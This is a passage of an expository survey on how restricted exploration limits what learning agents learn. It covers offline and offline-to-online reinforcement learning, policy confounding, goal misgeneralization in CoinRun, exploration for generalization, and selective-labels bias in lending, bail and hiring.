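How much the remedy helps depends on the data. In a maze task with varied data, CQL and Cal-QL did about equally well. When all the data came from a controller that always ran from the same starting point to the same goal, CQL's performance dropped at the start of practice and never recovered, while Cal-QL's did not drop. So ordinary pessimism is riskiest with narrow data, which is what restricted exploration tends to produce. (Penalties for unsafe actions can make an agent timid too, but by a different route, which a later section covers.)

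### When offline learning works

Offline learning has had real successes, and *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) explains one important kind. On three simulated robot tasks, it compares the offline method CQL, trained on a noisy expert's attempts, including failures, with plain imitation of a flawless expert, using the same amount of data for each. CQL succeeded in 86% to 92% of attempts and imitation in 15% to 33%. When CQL was trained only on the flawless expert's data, it succeeded in 24% to 52%, even after careful tuning. A large part of its advantage therefore came from the noise. The agent could see what happens slightly off the expert's path and learn from the rewards which deviations to avoid.

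The paper also proves that, in long tasks where an episode's total reward is bounded, the shortfall of offline learning can grow with the square root of the task's length, while the guaranteed bound on imitation's shortfall grows with the length itself. This result requires the data to cover the states and actions that the best policy uses, except those it uses only rarely.

That condition reconciles the result with the one about nearly optimal starting policies. A noisy version of the best policy that takes the right action 90% of the time completes the ten-step chain in 35% of episodes. The policy that goes straight to the dead end never completes it, although it earns almost as much as the best policy. Offline learning therefore needs a logging policy that behaves like the best policy, not just one that earns a similar reward.

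Unlike the chain, many tasks also require a specific action at only some steps. Kumar and colleagues point out that a robot arm can approach an object in many ways and needs precision only when grasping it. If only two of the chain's ten choices mattered, a random policy would complete it once in 16 episodes on average.

Xiao and colleagues object that the promising benchmark results almost always come from data collected by a noisy, nearly optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic. Their objection seems too strong for tasks that skilled people or good controllers already perform. But cautious operators may well remove the noise, since random deviations from a good policy are the kind of action they want to prevent.

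### From offline to online learning

Recent work focuses on the moment when an agent trained offline starts to collect its own data. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, found that discarding the old data then can ruin the agent's performance. On a simulated kitchen task, CQL's success rate fell almost to zero and did not recover. Cal-QL's also fell and then recovered, but Cal-QL had trouble improving beyond its earlier level. The new data included transitions to states and actions with very low pessimistic value estimates, and the update rule passed these low estimates on to the actions the agent was actually taking.

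Their solution is to start with a warm-up, in which the agent runs its existing policy for 5,000 steps without changing it. The agent then learns from these and later records with an ordinary online algorithm and no pessimism. On a real robot arm that had to insert a peg, this raised the success rate from 13 out of 20 to 20 out of 20 in 18 minutes, including 11 minutes of warm-up. An agent that started from scratch with access to the old data still scored 0 out of 20 after 50 minutes.

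Later work showed that discarding the data is not always right. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposed comparing the average reward in the old data with what the pretrained policy earns. If the policy is clearly better, the agent should stay close to it, for example through a warm-up. If the data are clearly better, the agent should keep training on them. Across 63 combinations of task, dataset and training method, this rule was right in 45 and favored the worse approach in three. In most of the other 15, either the rule predicted a difference and the two approaches did about equally well, or it predicted no difference and one did better.

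*Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a second value function, trained specifically for the online phase, so that the agent doesn't depend entirely on its old estimates.

None of this has eliminated the initial drop. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that further training with IQL, another popular offline method, lowered performance in most of the simulated locomotion tasks tested, contrary to earlier reports. On the hopping robot, performance fell sharply at first but was above its starting level after a million steps.

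*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) measured how long the drop lasts with a newer method. Half of its 24 runs had returned to their earlier level within about 12,000 steps, and all within 38,000. In one running simulation, the drop was about seven times as large when the agent's task changed online as when it stayed the same. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying large updates.

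Whether a drop of that length is acceptable depends on the system. A robot that acts ten times a second takes 12,000 steps in 20 minutes. If the drop lasted as many steps for an agent treating sepsis, with 15 decisions per patient, the agent would do worse than its starting policy for about 800 patients.

A warm-up limits this risk because the agent takes no experimental actions during it. However, the agent then collects data only about its existing policy. If the agent that learned at night began its first day with a warm-up, it would learn that configuration A is slow at high load, but it would still have to try B to learn that B is faster.

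## Shortcuts learned from a narrow range of experience

An agent can learn to ignore information it needs if its recent experience makes that information redundant. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) use the term policy confounding for one way this happens, in which a correlation between features and rewards exists only because the agent keeps following one policy.

One example is an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. The shortest route to the coffee machine avoids the printer room, so the robot normally enters that room only when someone wants copies. It can therefore learn to make copies whenever it is there. If the shortest route is later blocked, the robot goes through the printer room to get coffee and makes copies that nobody requested.

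### The Frozen T-Maze

Suau and colleagues tested this in 2023 in a small maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, then walks to one of two goals at the other end. The goal that matches the signal gives a reward of +1, the other gives −1, and each step gives −0.1. The agent always sees its location but has to remember the signal.

Once the agent has found short routes, it takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. It can then forget the signal, because an agent on the upper path must have seen green. As long as it keeps to these two paths, it always reaches the right goal.

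The test version of the maze has ice in the middle, which makes the agent slide from one path to the other. An agent that saw green ends up on the lower path and walks to the purple goal. The original maze also allowed the agent to change paths, so the ice only takes it to places it could have reached in training.

The researchers trained agents with PPO, a widely used on-policy method. The agents did better on the ice at first, then worse as they settled on fixed routes, but they continued to do well in the original maze. To find out why, the researchers swapped the remembered signal from green to purple and measured how much the agent's choices changed. Near the end of the upper path, the swap had a strong effect after 10,000 training steps but none by 100,000, which showed that the agent had learned to use the signal and then unlearned it.

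This differs from the covariate shift described earlier because the agent once had the relevant experience, but later experience, all from the same two routes, crowded it out.

The same thing could happen in the server example. Suppose the agent runs configuration A at night and B by day, and also decides when to make backups, which are harmless only at low load. It could learn to start a backup whenever A is running. If B broke down one afternoon and all the traffic went to A, the agent would start a backup while the load was high.

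### Enough information for the usual path

A neural network tends to ignore inputs that don't improve its predictions. Let Φ(s) be the part of state s that the agent takes into account. This part is sufficient if, for every state and every action,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a) and P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

where s′ is the next state. In other words, whatever the agent ignores makes no difference to its reward or to what it will take into account next. Researchers call such a representation Markov.

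Suau and colleagues call a representation π-Markov if the two equations hold for the states that policy π visits and the actions it takes there, but not necessarily for others. In the T-Maze, location and signal together are sufficient everywhere. After the first step, location alone is sufficient only while the agent stays on one of its two usual paths.

The paper defines policy confounding by comparing what the agent observes with what would happen if someone intervened. An agent that follows its usual policy always gets +1 at the green goal. If someone placed it there, it would get +1 or −1, depending on the signal. A representation is confounded if observation and intervention give different answers. The paper proves that this always happens when an agent following its policy needs only some of the variables in a minimal sufficient representation.

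The agent's training results can't reveal the problem, because on the usual paths an agent that uses only location earns as much reward as one that also uses the signal. An agent that stores a separate table entry for every state avoids this problem because it never merges states, but such a table is impractical for large tasks.

An agent may also rely on irrelevant cues. If a game always starts the same way and the agent always plays the same moves, the clock on the screen shows where the agent is. Suau and colleagues cite research from 2020 in which agents used game timers and background clouds as cues. This is some evidence that policy confounding occurs outside small mazes, although their own experiments do not measure how common it is in realistic settings.

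### Keeping varied experience

An off-policy agent can keep learning from older, more varied experience. Suau and colleagues also trained agents with DQN, a form of Q-learning that stores past steps in a buffer and learns from random samples of them. Agents whose buffer held 100,000 steps still did well on the ice long after they had settled on their routes. Their performance there declined when the buffer held only 10,000 steps, because it soon contained little but the same two routes.

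Random actions helped as well. DQN with the small buffer did well when it kept taking a random action 10% of the time. PPO's results no longer declined when the maze replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones.

But random actions did not help in another task, Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key from one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. After enough training, the agent always has the key when it gets near the door, so it stops checking. It then fails a test in which it starts near the door without the key. Random actions probably didn't prevent this because a few wrong steps rarely take an agent all the way to the door without passing the key.

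### Advantages

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found that a common ingredient of on-policy methods can reduce policy confounding. These methods make each action that the agent tried more or less likely, depending on a score. The score can be Q(s, a), the total reward expected after the action. More often it is the advantage, which is Q(s, a) minus the average value of all the situations that look the same to the agent. Suau proved that the advantage equals

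A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here P(s, a | Φ(s)) is how often this state-action pair occurs among all the pairs that look the same to the agent, and Q̃ is the average value of the other pairs. For a very common pair, the first factor is close to zero, so the score is small.

Suau calculated the scores for an agent that stands next to the door in Key2Door and pays attention only to its location. Moving towards the door has a Q-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. The advantages depend on how often the agent takes the best action:

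| How often the agent takes the best action | Has the key when next to the door | Advantage of moving to the door with the key | Advantage of moving to the door without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

With Q-values as scores, every success makes the agent more likely to move to the door, and a failure without the key changes nothing, since its score is 0. The agent therefore learns to move to the door whether or not it has the key. With advantages as scores, the usual success soon has almost no effect, while the rare failure strongly discourages the move.

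In the experiments, agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three tasks from the 2023 paper, and agents trained on Q-values did badly. PPO had failed in 2023 even though it uses advantages. Suau attributes this to the fact that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the small scores large again. When PPO rescaled them in Key2Door, it failed the test.

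A large score for a rare failure only matters if the failure occurs. The agent in the last row arrives without the key at most about once in a thousand visits. If a safety rule kept it away from the door until it had the key, it would never arrive without it, and there would be no failure to learn from. Suau also points out that advantages offer no guarantee and that the three tasks were simple and designed to expose the problem.

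### Correlations built into the environment

The correlations that policy confounding creates stop holding as soon as the agent leaves its usual path, but other misleading correlations hold wherever the agent goes because the designers built them into the environment.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level, and the only reward is for collecting a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then moved the coin. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

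*CoinRun* (2023), a later study, repeated the test with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. It seems to have picked up most coins only because they were in its way, and it ran past the ones it missed.

Exploring the training levels more would not have helped. The coin lies next to the wall at the end, and reaching it finishes the level, so the agent can never see the end of a level without a coin there. Training on many levels didn't help either, because they all had the coin in the same place.

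Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became rarer as they randomized the coin's position in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect them wherever they were.

*CUPID* (2025) found the same kind of failure in a real robot that learned from demonstrations. The robot arm had to pull a book from a shelf, using a different motion if another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, white backgrounds coincided with the horizontal pull. The robot therefore often pulled horizontally when the background was white, even when another book lay on top, which made the upper book fall. It succeeded in only 44% of attempts. After the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data, it succeeded in 84%.

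Restrictions on exploration can also create such correlations. If an agent may experiment only at night, low load and darkness always occur together, and no permitted experiment can separate them. Similarly, a language-model agent trained only in sandboxes may mistake a real system for a simulated one (covered in a later section).

### A 5×5 grid

Exploration can also help in a simpler way, by teaching the agent about places it doesn't need during training but will need later. *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) tests this on a grid of 25 squares. During training, the agent always starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. It earns 2 points for getting there and loses 0.04 points for each step that doesn't reach it. In the test, it starts in the bottom left corner instead.

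One agent explored with ε-greedy, and the other with a version of UCB that had a separate bonus for each action in each state. Both stored their estimates in a table, so neither could ignore part of its input.

In 100 runs of 1,000 episodes each, both agents quickly learned the best route for the training task. From the new corner, UCB reliably found the best route, while ε-greedy's results were much worse on average and varied widely. An agent that gets stuck loses 0.04 points per step until the episode ends after 250 steps, for a total of −10, whereas the best route earns 1.72.

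The ε-greedy agent failed even though it took many random actions. Jiang and colleagues tried ten values of ε and reported results for the best, 0.9. Random steps from the same corner seldom reach the far side of the grid, whereas UCB's bonus leads the agent to the actions it has tried least.

How the agents learned from their experience also mattered. Two other methods explored in fairly simple ways but learned from whole episodes instead of single steps, and their results fell between those of ε-greedy and UCB. The results were similar on a larger grid, where gusts of wind blew the agent off course during the test, much like the ice in the T-Maze.

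### Procgen

To see whether this carries over to harder problems, Jiang and colleagues used Procgen, a set of 16 video games, including CoinRun, that generate new levels automatically. Agents train on 200 levels of a game and then play new ones. Their method, EDE, makes five estimates of each action's value and favours actions whose estimates differ more. In the 2023 tests, EDE's median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the best earlier method of the same type, and its average over the middle half of the scores was more than twice QR-DQN's.

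Results for individual games varied much more:

| Game | PPO | Best of the seven earlier methods listed | EDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 4.2 | 13.3 |
| Bigfish | 3.7 | 18.5 | 22.1 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Chaser | 3.5 | 9.8 | 1.6 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 9.6 | 0.7 |

Dodgeball is better evidence than Bigfish, because Jiang and colleagues tuned EDE's settings on Bigfish. The low scores have more than one cause. In Miner, EDE scored only 1.1 even on the training levels, so it had barely learned the game. In Heist, however, it scored 7.2 on the training levels and 1.5 on new ones, so better exploration did not stop it from learning things that were true only of the training levels.

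It is also hard to say why EDE did well where it did. Better exploration may directly help an agent generalize, or it may help the agent learn the training levels. In many Procgen games, methods that do well on the training levels also do well on new ones. Jiang and colleagues point out that both explanations may be true. The grid is clearer evidence that exploration itself helps agents generalize, because both agents had mastered the training task there.

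### States the agent can never reach

In the grid, the agent could have visited the new starting corner during training. It is less obvious why exploration should help with states that no action in training could produce. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on a cross-shaped maze. The agent starts at the end of one arm and must reach the centre. Each of the four training tasks has a different starting arm and background colour. The test uses a background colour that the agent has never seen.

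On the shortest routes, each colour appears with only one direction, so the colour alone determines the right move. PPO learned all four tasks but often failed with the new colour. If the agent instead visits every arm against every background, it sees the same position in four colours, with the same correct move each time. This resembles data augmentation, in which engineers recolour or crop training images so that a network learns to ignore such changes.

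Their method, also called Explore-Go, has the agent begin every training episode by exploring without regard to reward for a random number of steps, up to a set limit. The agent then treats the place it has reached as its starting point and learns only from what happens afterwards. With a limit of eight steps, PPO did significantly better on the new background.

This works only if the agent can move freely. In the cross-shaped maze, it can step directly from the end of one arm to the next. If a safety rule confined it to the arm where it started, it would still see each colour with only one direction, however much it explored that arm.

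### More exploration, less accurate values

*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) found that extra exploration can also make an agent's value estimates less accurate. The agent had to find a goal in a four-room building, with 200 layouts for training and 200 for testing. Adding some random steps to DQN's replay buffer slightly improved its results on new layouts but increased the average error in its value estimates.

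As in offline learning, DQN's update for an exploratory step relies on its estimate of the next state's value. That estimate may be wrong if the agent hasn't followed its own policy from that state. Explore-Go avoids much of this problem because the agent continues from the unfamiliar state with its ordinary policy and observes the rewards that follow.

Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with two methods that explore throughout training, one of them taken from EDE. Both covered more of the possible states and actions than ordinary DQN. The one from EDE also covered more than Explore-Go, but its value estimates were much less accurate and it did worse on new layouts. Accurate estimates therefore seem to matter as well as varied data, although the researchers note that their experiments do not fully separate the two. Explore-Go also improved results in a first-person maze where the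 agent could see only part of its surroundings. Most of the tasks involved reaching a place or position, so the benefit may not extend to other kinds of task.

### When exploration wastes effort

An agent that will face only its training task gains nothing from exploring further once it has found the best policy. Even when it will face new tasks, exploration can be inefficient in at least two ways.

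An agent may explore things that it can't learn. Some outcomes are uncertain because the agent lacks data, and others because they are random. An agent that explores whatever is uncertain keeps returning to the random outcomes, although more data will not make them predictable. In the Procgen tests by Jiang and colleagues, two methods that did not separate these kinds of uncertainty did worse than DQN with ε-greedy exploration.

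Exploration may also fail to find anything new. When Weltevrede and colleagues tested Explore-Go on Procgen in 2024, they found no significant difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 games. Explore-Go was perhaps better in three and slightly worse in two. In all three, other objects move by themselves, so the situation changes even if the agent hardly moves. The researchers suspect that in the other games the exploration phase was too poor to reach interesting starting points. The phase lasted up to 200 steps, about 100 on average, and the main agent learned nothing from them.

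## Why options that look bad early stay underrated

Even if operators set no limits, an agent restricts its own exploration when it avoids whatever has gone badly. Suppose two options are equally good, but in the first few trials one is lucky and the other unlucky. The agent keeps using the lucky option, and more results soon bring that option's average down to its true value. The agent stops trying the unlucky option, so the average for that one stays too low.

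Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. A cat burnt by a hot stove sensibly avoids hot stoves, but Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, adds that it will never jump on a cold one either. Denrell and March used the effect to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risky and unfamiliar options. Learners who learn slowly or remember past results less reliably are less prone to the effect, because they go back to options that once went badly. However, they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

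### Two draws, then one or ten

Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that an option can stay underrated even if the learner only tries it less often, rather than avoiding it completely. For example, a firm that has had bad luck with graduates of one university may still hire a few of them, but too few to correct its impression quickly.

In Denrell's example, an option's results follow a normal distribution with a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two results. If their average is positive, it draws ten more, and if not, it draws one more. It then takes the plain average of all its results. The expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of final averages are negative.

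The bias arises because the first two draws have more weight in the final average when they are bad. If they average +1, ten more draws follow and add nothing on average, so the final average is about 2/12 = 0.17. If they average −1, only one more draw follows, and the final average is about −2/3 = −0.67. Good and bad starts are equally common and average +0.56 and −0.56. They end at about +0.09 and −0.38, and the midpoint of these is −0.141.

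More generally, suppose that the learner starts with k draws, then takes h more if their average is above a threshold c, and l more otherwise. If the true mean is 0 and the standard deviation is σ, then

E[final average] = − [ σ · √k · (h − l) / ( √(2π) · (k + l) · (k + h) ) ] · exp( −c²k / (2σ²) )

The bias disappears if h = l, because the amount of data then no longer depends on early luck. If the learner draws more after a bad start than after a good one, the bias becomes positive. Noisier results make the bias larger, which is one reason risky options are underrated most. With σ = 5, the example's bias is −0.705.

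An operator who withdraws a new server configuration after one bad night applies an extreme version of the rule, with l = 0. In the example, this increases the bias from −0.141 to −0.235. Waiting longer before deciding reduces the bias substantially. With 20 initial draws instead of two, and the original rule of ten more draws or one more, it is only −0.025.

Denrell also proved that if a better start always leads to more draws, the expected final average is below the true mean for any distribution with a finite mean, not just the normal distribution.

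### Bayesian learners

The learner in this example ignores how little data it has after a bad start. A Bayesian learner accounts for this by starting with a prior belief about which values are likely and moving further from it as evidence accumulates.

Denrell therefore let the true mean vary from one option to the next, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each learner knew this distribution and used the same sampling rule as before. The final beliefs average 0 across all learners, so there is no bias overall. But 53.4% of learners end up with a negative belief when the noise variance is 1, and 57.7% when it is 5, although only half of the options have a negative mean.

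Both results hold because learners with negative beliefs have seen less data, so their beliefs stay closer to zero than those of learners with positive beliefs. Many slightly negative beliefs balance fewer strongly positive ones. In the noisier case, about 58 out of 100 learners would therefore reject an option that is as likely to be good as bad, even though each reasons correctly from its own data.

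### Losers too low, winners too high

Standard bandit algorithms have the same problem with plain averages. In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved that under ε-greedy and common versions of UCB, the expected average for every option, including the best, is lower than its true mean. In their simplest example, the agent tries two options once each and then repeats whichever did better. If both succeed half the time, the expected average for each is 43.75% after three rounds.

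That result applies when the analyst fixes the option and the stopping time in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) showed in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the bias can be positive if the data influence either choice. For example, someone who tests an option until its first success will, on average, record a success rate of 69% if the true rate is 50%. Picking the option with the highest average also favours lucky ones. An operator who stops an experiment when one option looks good may therefore overestimate that option, underestimate those the agent neglected, and so exaggerate the winner's lead.

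### Loans, bail and medical tests

Institutions can make the same mistake on a much larger scale. A bank has to lend to people to find out whether they repay, and a judge has to release defendants to find out whether they reoffend while awaiting trial. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) formalised this, using "label" to mean the outcome that a model learns to predict.

Medical researchers have long known a version of this problem as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). If doctors order a definitive test only for patients they suspect of having a disease, the records misrepresent how well earlier signs predict the disease.

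This can harm a group of people even when no one is prejudiced. *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning* (2020) models a series of firms that share data about past hires and always choose the candidate who looks best. By chance, the early data may make a minority group look less skilled than it is. Firms then hire mostly from the majority, so they learn little more about the minority, and the error can last indefinitely.

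Such errors matter more when many decisions rely on similar models. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk assessment tools when deciding on pretrial release.

### How retraining locks in an error

One might expect a model to correct itself as new data arrive. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, describe why this may not happen at a bank:

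1. The bank trains a model on past loans.
2. The model scores new applicants, and the bank lends to those with good scores.
3. The bank learns which of these borrowers repay, but learns nothing about the people it rejected.
4. The bank adds the new loans to its data, retrains the model and returns to step 2.

If the model underestimates a group's risk, the bank makes bad loans and the defaults correct the model. If the model overestimates the risk, the bank makes few or no loans to that group, so the bank gets little evidence of the error.

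*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives an extreme example in which every loan applicant would repay. A feature x is +1 for 10% of applicants and −1 for the other 90%. The model estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ is a number between 0 and some limit, and the bank lends whenever this estimate is at least 50%.

Suppose θ starts at 0.5. The model then gives the first group a 62% chance of repaying and the second group 38%, so the bank lends only to the first. All these borrowers repay, and retraining on their loans raises θ to its upper limit. If that limit is 5, the estimates become 99.3% and 0.7%. The bank is now almost certain that the second group, 90% of applicants, would default, although it has never lent to any of them. Retraining on everyone's outcomes would have set θ to 0, and the bank would have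 lent to everyone.

This model is deliberately crude. A single number controls both groups' estimates, so raising one lowers the other. A model with a separate estimate for each group would not become more certain that the second group defaults, but it would still reject that group at 38% and never learn that the estimate was wrong.

*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a similar loop in AI agents with a gate, a component that scores proposed actions and lets only the promising ones run. If the gate scores a good action too low, the agent never takes it and the score never improves. Choosing more randomly among the actions that pass the gate doesn't help, because the others still have no chance of running. The paper's remedy is to give every proposed action some minimum chance, which is hard to reconcile with a gate that also has to block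 dangerous actions. (An early penalty can put an agent off a useful action in much the same way, as the next section explains.)

### Where nobody was ever accepted

If a bank accepts some applicants of every kind, it can correct its data with importance weights. But if it has never accepted anyone with a certain profile, it has no loans to such applicants to reweight. This is the same failure of overlap that occurs in off-policy evaluation.

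*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that such gaps in the data are common when experts make the decisions, because outcomes are never observed for the cases experts find easiest to reject. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model trained on released defendants can still estimate their risk, but only by extrapolating from people with other charges.

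Weights can also fail where there is overlap. A judge may release one of two defendants with identical records because of something that happened in the courtroom. The released defendant's behavior is then a poor guide to how the other would have behaved. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies how accurate and fair an algorithm could be in such cases. When decision-makers use information that is missing from the data, the paper derives only bounds for certain measures of error. Its exact answers require overlap and decision-makers who use no such information.

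### Hiring as exploration

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, tested whether an algorithm that explores would choose different people to invite to a first interview. They used a Fortune 500 company's records of applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science.

One algorithm used supervised learning, which means that it learned from past examples and picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The other used UCB, so it added a bonus for applicants about whom its prediction was uncertain. Both updated their data with the results of the interviews they chose. The 2024 revision of the paper gives these results:

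| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| UCB | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms were much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. But supervised learning more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, while UCB more than doubled it. Although UCB had no diversity target, it chose more of these applicants because the company had interviewed few similar people and the predictions about them were uncertain.

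The study itself had to deal with selective labels, since nobody knows whether an applicant without an interview would have got the job. Li and colleagues approached this in three ways:

- Among people who did have an interview, those with high scores from either algorithm were much more likely to get the job. The recruiters' own preferences had almost no relation to who got it.
- For the full set of applicants, they weighted the known results to represent similar people without interviews. This gave the hiring rates in the table.
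- The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were stricter than others. Applicants whom strict recruiters chose did no better than those whom lenient recruiters chose, which suggests that the recruiters were not using valuable information missing from the data.

The evidence that exploration can bring in overlooked candidates is therefore fairly strong for this company, but the test was retrospective. An algorithm learned an applicant's interview result only if a recruiter had also chosen that person, so UCB could not explore kinds of applicant whom the recruiters had always turned down. The main measure was also hiring, not job performance. Li and colleagues had performance ratings and promotion records for only a small group, although these pointed in the same direction.

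### A fairness measure that is always perfect

Selective labels can also hide the harm they cause. One common standard of fairness, equality of opportunity, requires a bank to lend to the same share of creditworthy applicants in each group. Suppose it lends to 90 of 100 creditworthy applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in another. The gap is 40 percentage points. But the bank learns who was creditworthy only among the people it lends to, so its data don't identify the creditworthy applicants it refused. The rate in its data is therefore 100% for both groups and the gap is zero, no matter how many creditworthy applicants it turned away.

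Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, tested how this affects algorithms designed to be fair. In their simulation, based on American credit scores, a borrower's score rose after repayment and fell after default. Three algorithms with fairness constraints, which received only the borrowers' outcomes, ended with true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.38 for an algorithm without such constraints.

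The paper's own algorithm predicts the missing outcomes and avoids policies under which accepted and rejected applicants differ too much. It therefore lends to some riskier applicants, which also provides data to improve its predictions. Its gap was 0.03. One of the other algorithms had a gap of 0.05 when it could see every outcome.

The new algorithm made about 60% less profit than the four with large gaps, though. Each simulated lender started with 1,000 units of money, and the new algorithm finished with 1,246, compared with about 1,625 to 1,630 for those four. The algorithm that saw every outcome finished with only 1,157, which suggests that much of the lost profit was due to the fairness target and not the missing data. In a second simulation, of school admissions, no algorithm reached the target gap of 0.05, and the new one had a gap of 0.12.

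### Who pays for the experiment

The main objection to exploration in these settings is that its mistakes harm other people. A borrower who defaults may find it harder to get credit later, and a defendant released as an experiment may hurt someone who never agreed to take part.

But a policy of never exploring also harms people in ways the records don't show. Lending records show which borrowers defaulted but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Court records show which released defendants reoffended but not which detained defendants, whom the law also presumes innocent until trial, would have stayed out of trouble.

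The strength of the objection depends on who bears the risk. A bank explores by granting extra loans to people who asked for them, and nobody has to lose a loan as long as the bank has enough money. An exploratory job interview takes a place from another applicant, but the harm is usually modest. In bail decisions, much of the risk falls on third parties, and the harm can be irreversible. The case for experimenting is much stronger for small loans than for releasing people accused of violent crimes.

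Where experiments are acceptable, they can be small. A 2024 method by Keswani and colleagues limits the expected share of bad decisions among the people accepted in each round. They reject accepting everyone at first, since few banks would take huge losses for a year or more to collect data. Suppose the limit is 10% and 5% of a bank's familiar borrowers default. Even if the bank assumes every unfamiliar borrower will default, it can make about one loan in 19 to such people. If it then finds that only 30% of them default, it can increase this to one in five. On two standard datasets, one about income and one about credit, the method found more of the qualified people in every group, with only a small loss in overall performance.

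Using bounds exposes fewer people to risk. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that the chance of repayment changes only gradually between similar applicants, which gives the same kind of bounds that Khan and colleagues used for off-policy evaluation. They then train the model on actual outcomes for accepted applicants and on the worst case within these bounds for rejected ones.

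The method was tested in a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, in which the bank's decisions also changed people's credit scores. It performed almost as well as a model trained on every applicant's outcome. Keeping data from earlier rounds made almost no difference to a model trained only on accepted applicants. A doubly robust estimator became very inaccurate, possibly because the bank's strict cut-off left no overlap between accepted and rejected applicants.

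As in off-policy evaluation, a bank can't learn from the available data how quickly the chance of repayment can change. In the simulation, setting this rate 50% too high or too low hardly affected performance, but a real bank might be further off. In an additional test, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated the rate from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. Accepting applicants at random is itself an experiment, so bounds may reduce the number of experiments a bank needs without eliminating them.

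A third possibility, which requires no experiment, is to trust the experts where they all agree. De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict the experts' decisions. If the model gives a case less than a 5% chance of acceptance, they assume the experts were right and add the experts' judgement to the data as if it were the outcome.

A 2018 study tested whether call workers' judgements could improve a model trained on data from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The data included only the first report about each of 47,305 children. Workers decided which reports to investigate, and the model had to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. Adding the workers' judgements made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because few reports were clear rejections. It helped a great deal in a second version of the data, in which the researchers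 had altered the labels so that confident rejections were always correct. A model trained only on investigated cases did badly on this second version, but its errors showed up only when the test also included the rejected cases.

That second test took as given an assumption the method depends on. If every loan officer refused applicants from one neighbourhood because of a shared prejudice, the method would record all those applicants as defaulters. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) is more cautious. It studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions can prevent anyone from learning whether a patient would have recovered. The paper evaluates models separately on patients whose outcomes are certain and on those whose outcomes experts could only guess, so a model's agreement with the experts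 does not count as proof that it is right.

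## What agents fail to learn under safety constraints

Engineers often give a learning agent an explicit safety constraint when a single mistake could do serious damage, such as wrecking a drone. The constraint might limit how much harm the agent may do or define a set of states it must not leave.

Under safety constraints, an agent can fail to learn something useful for three reasons. It may have no safe way to get the experience it needs. It may overestimate the danger and stop trying. Or another component may handle the danger so reliably that the agent never learns to handle it itself.

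### Growing a safe set

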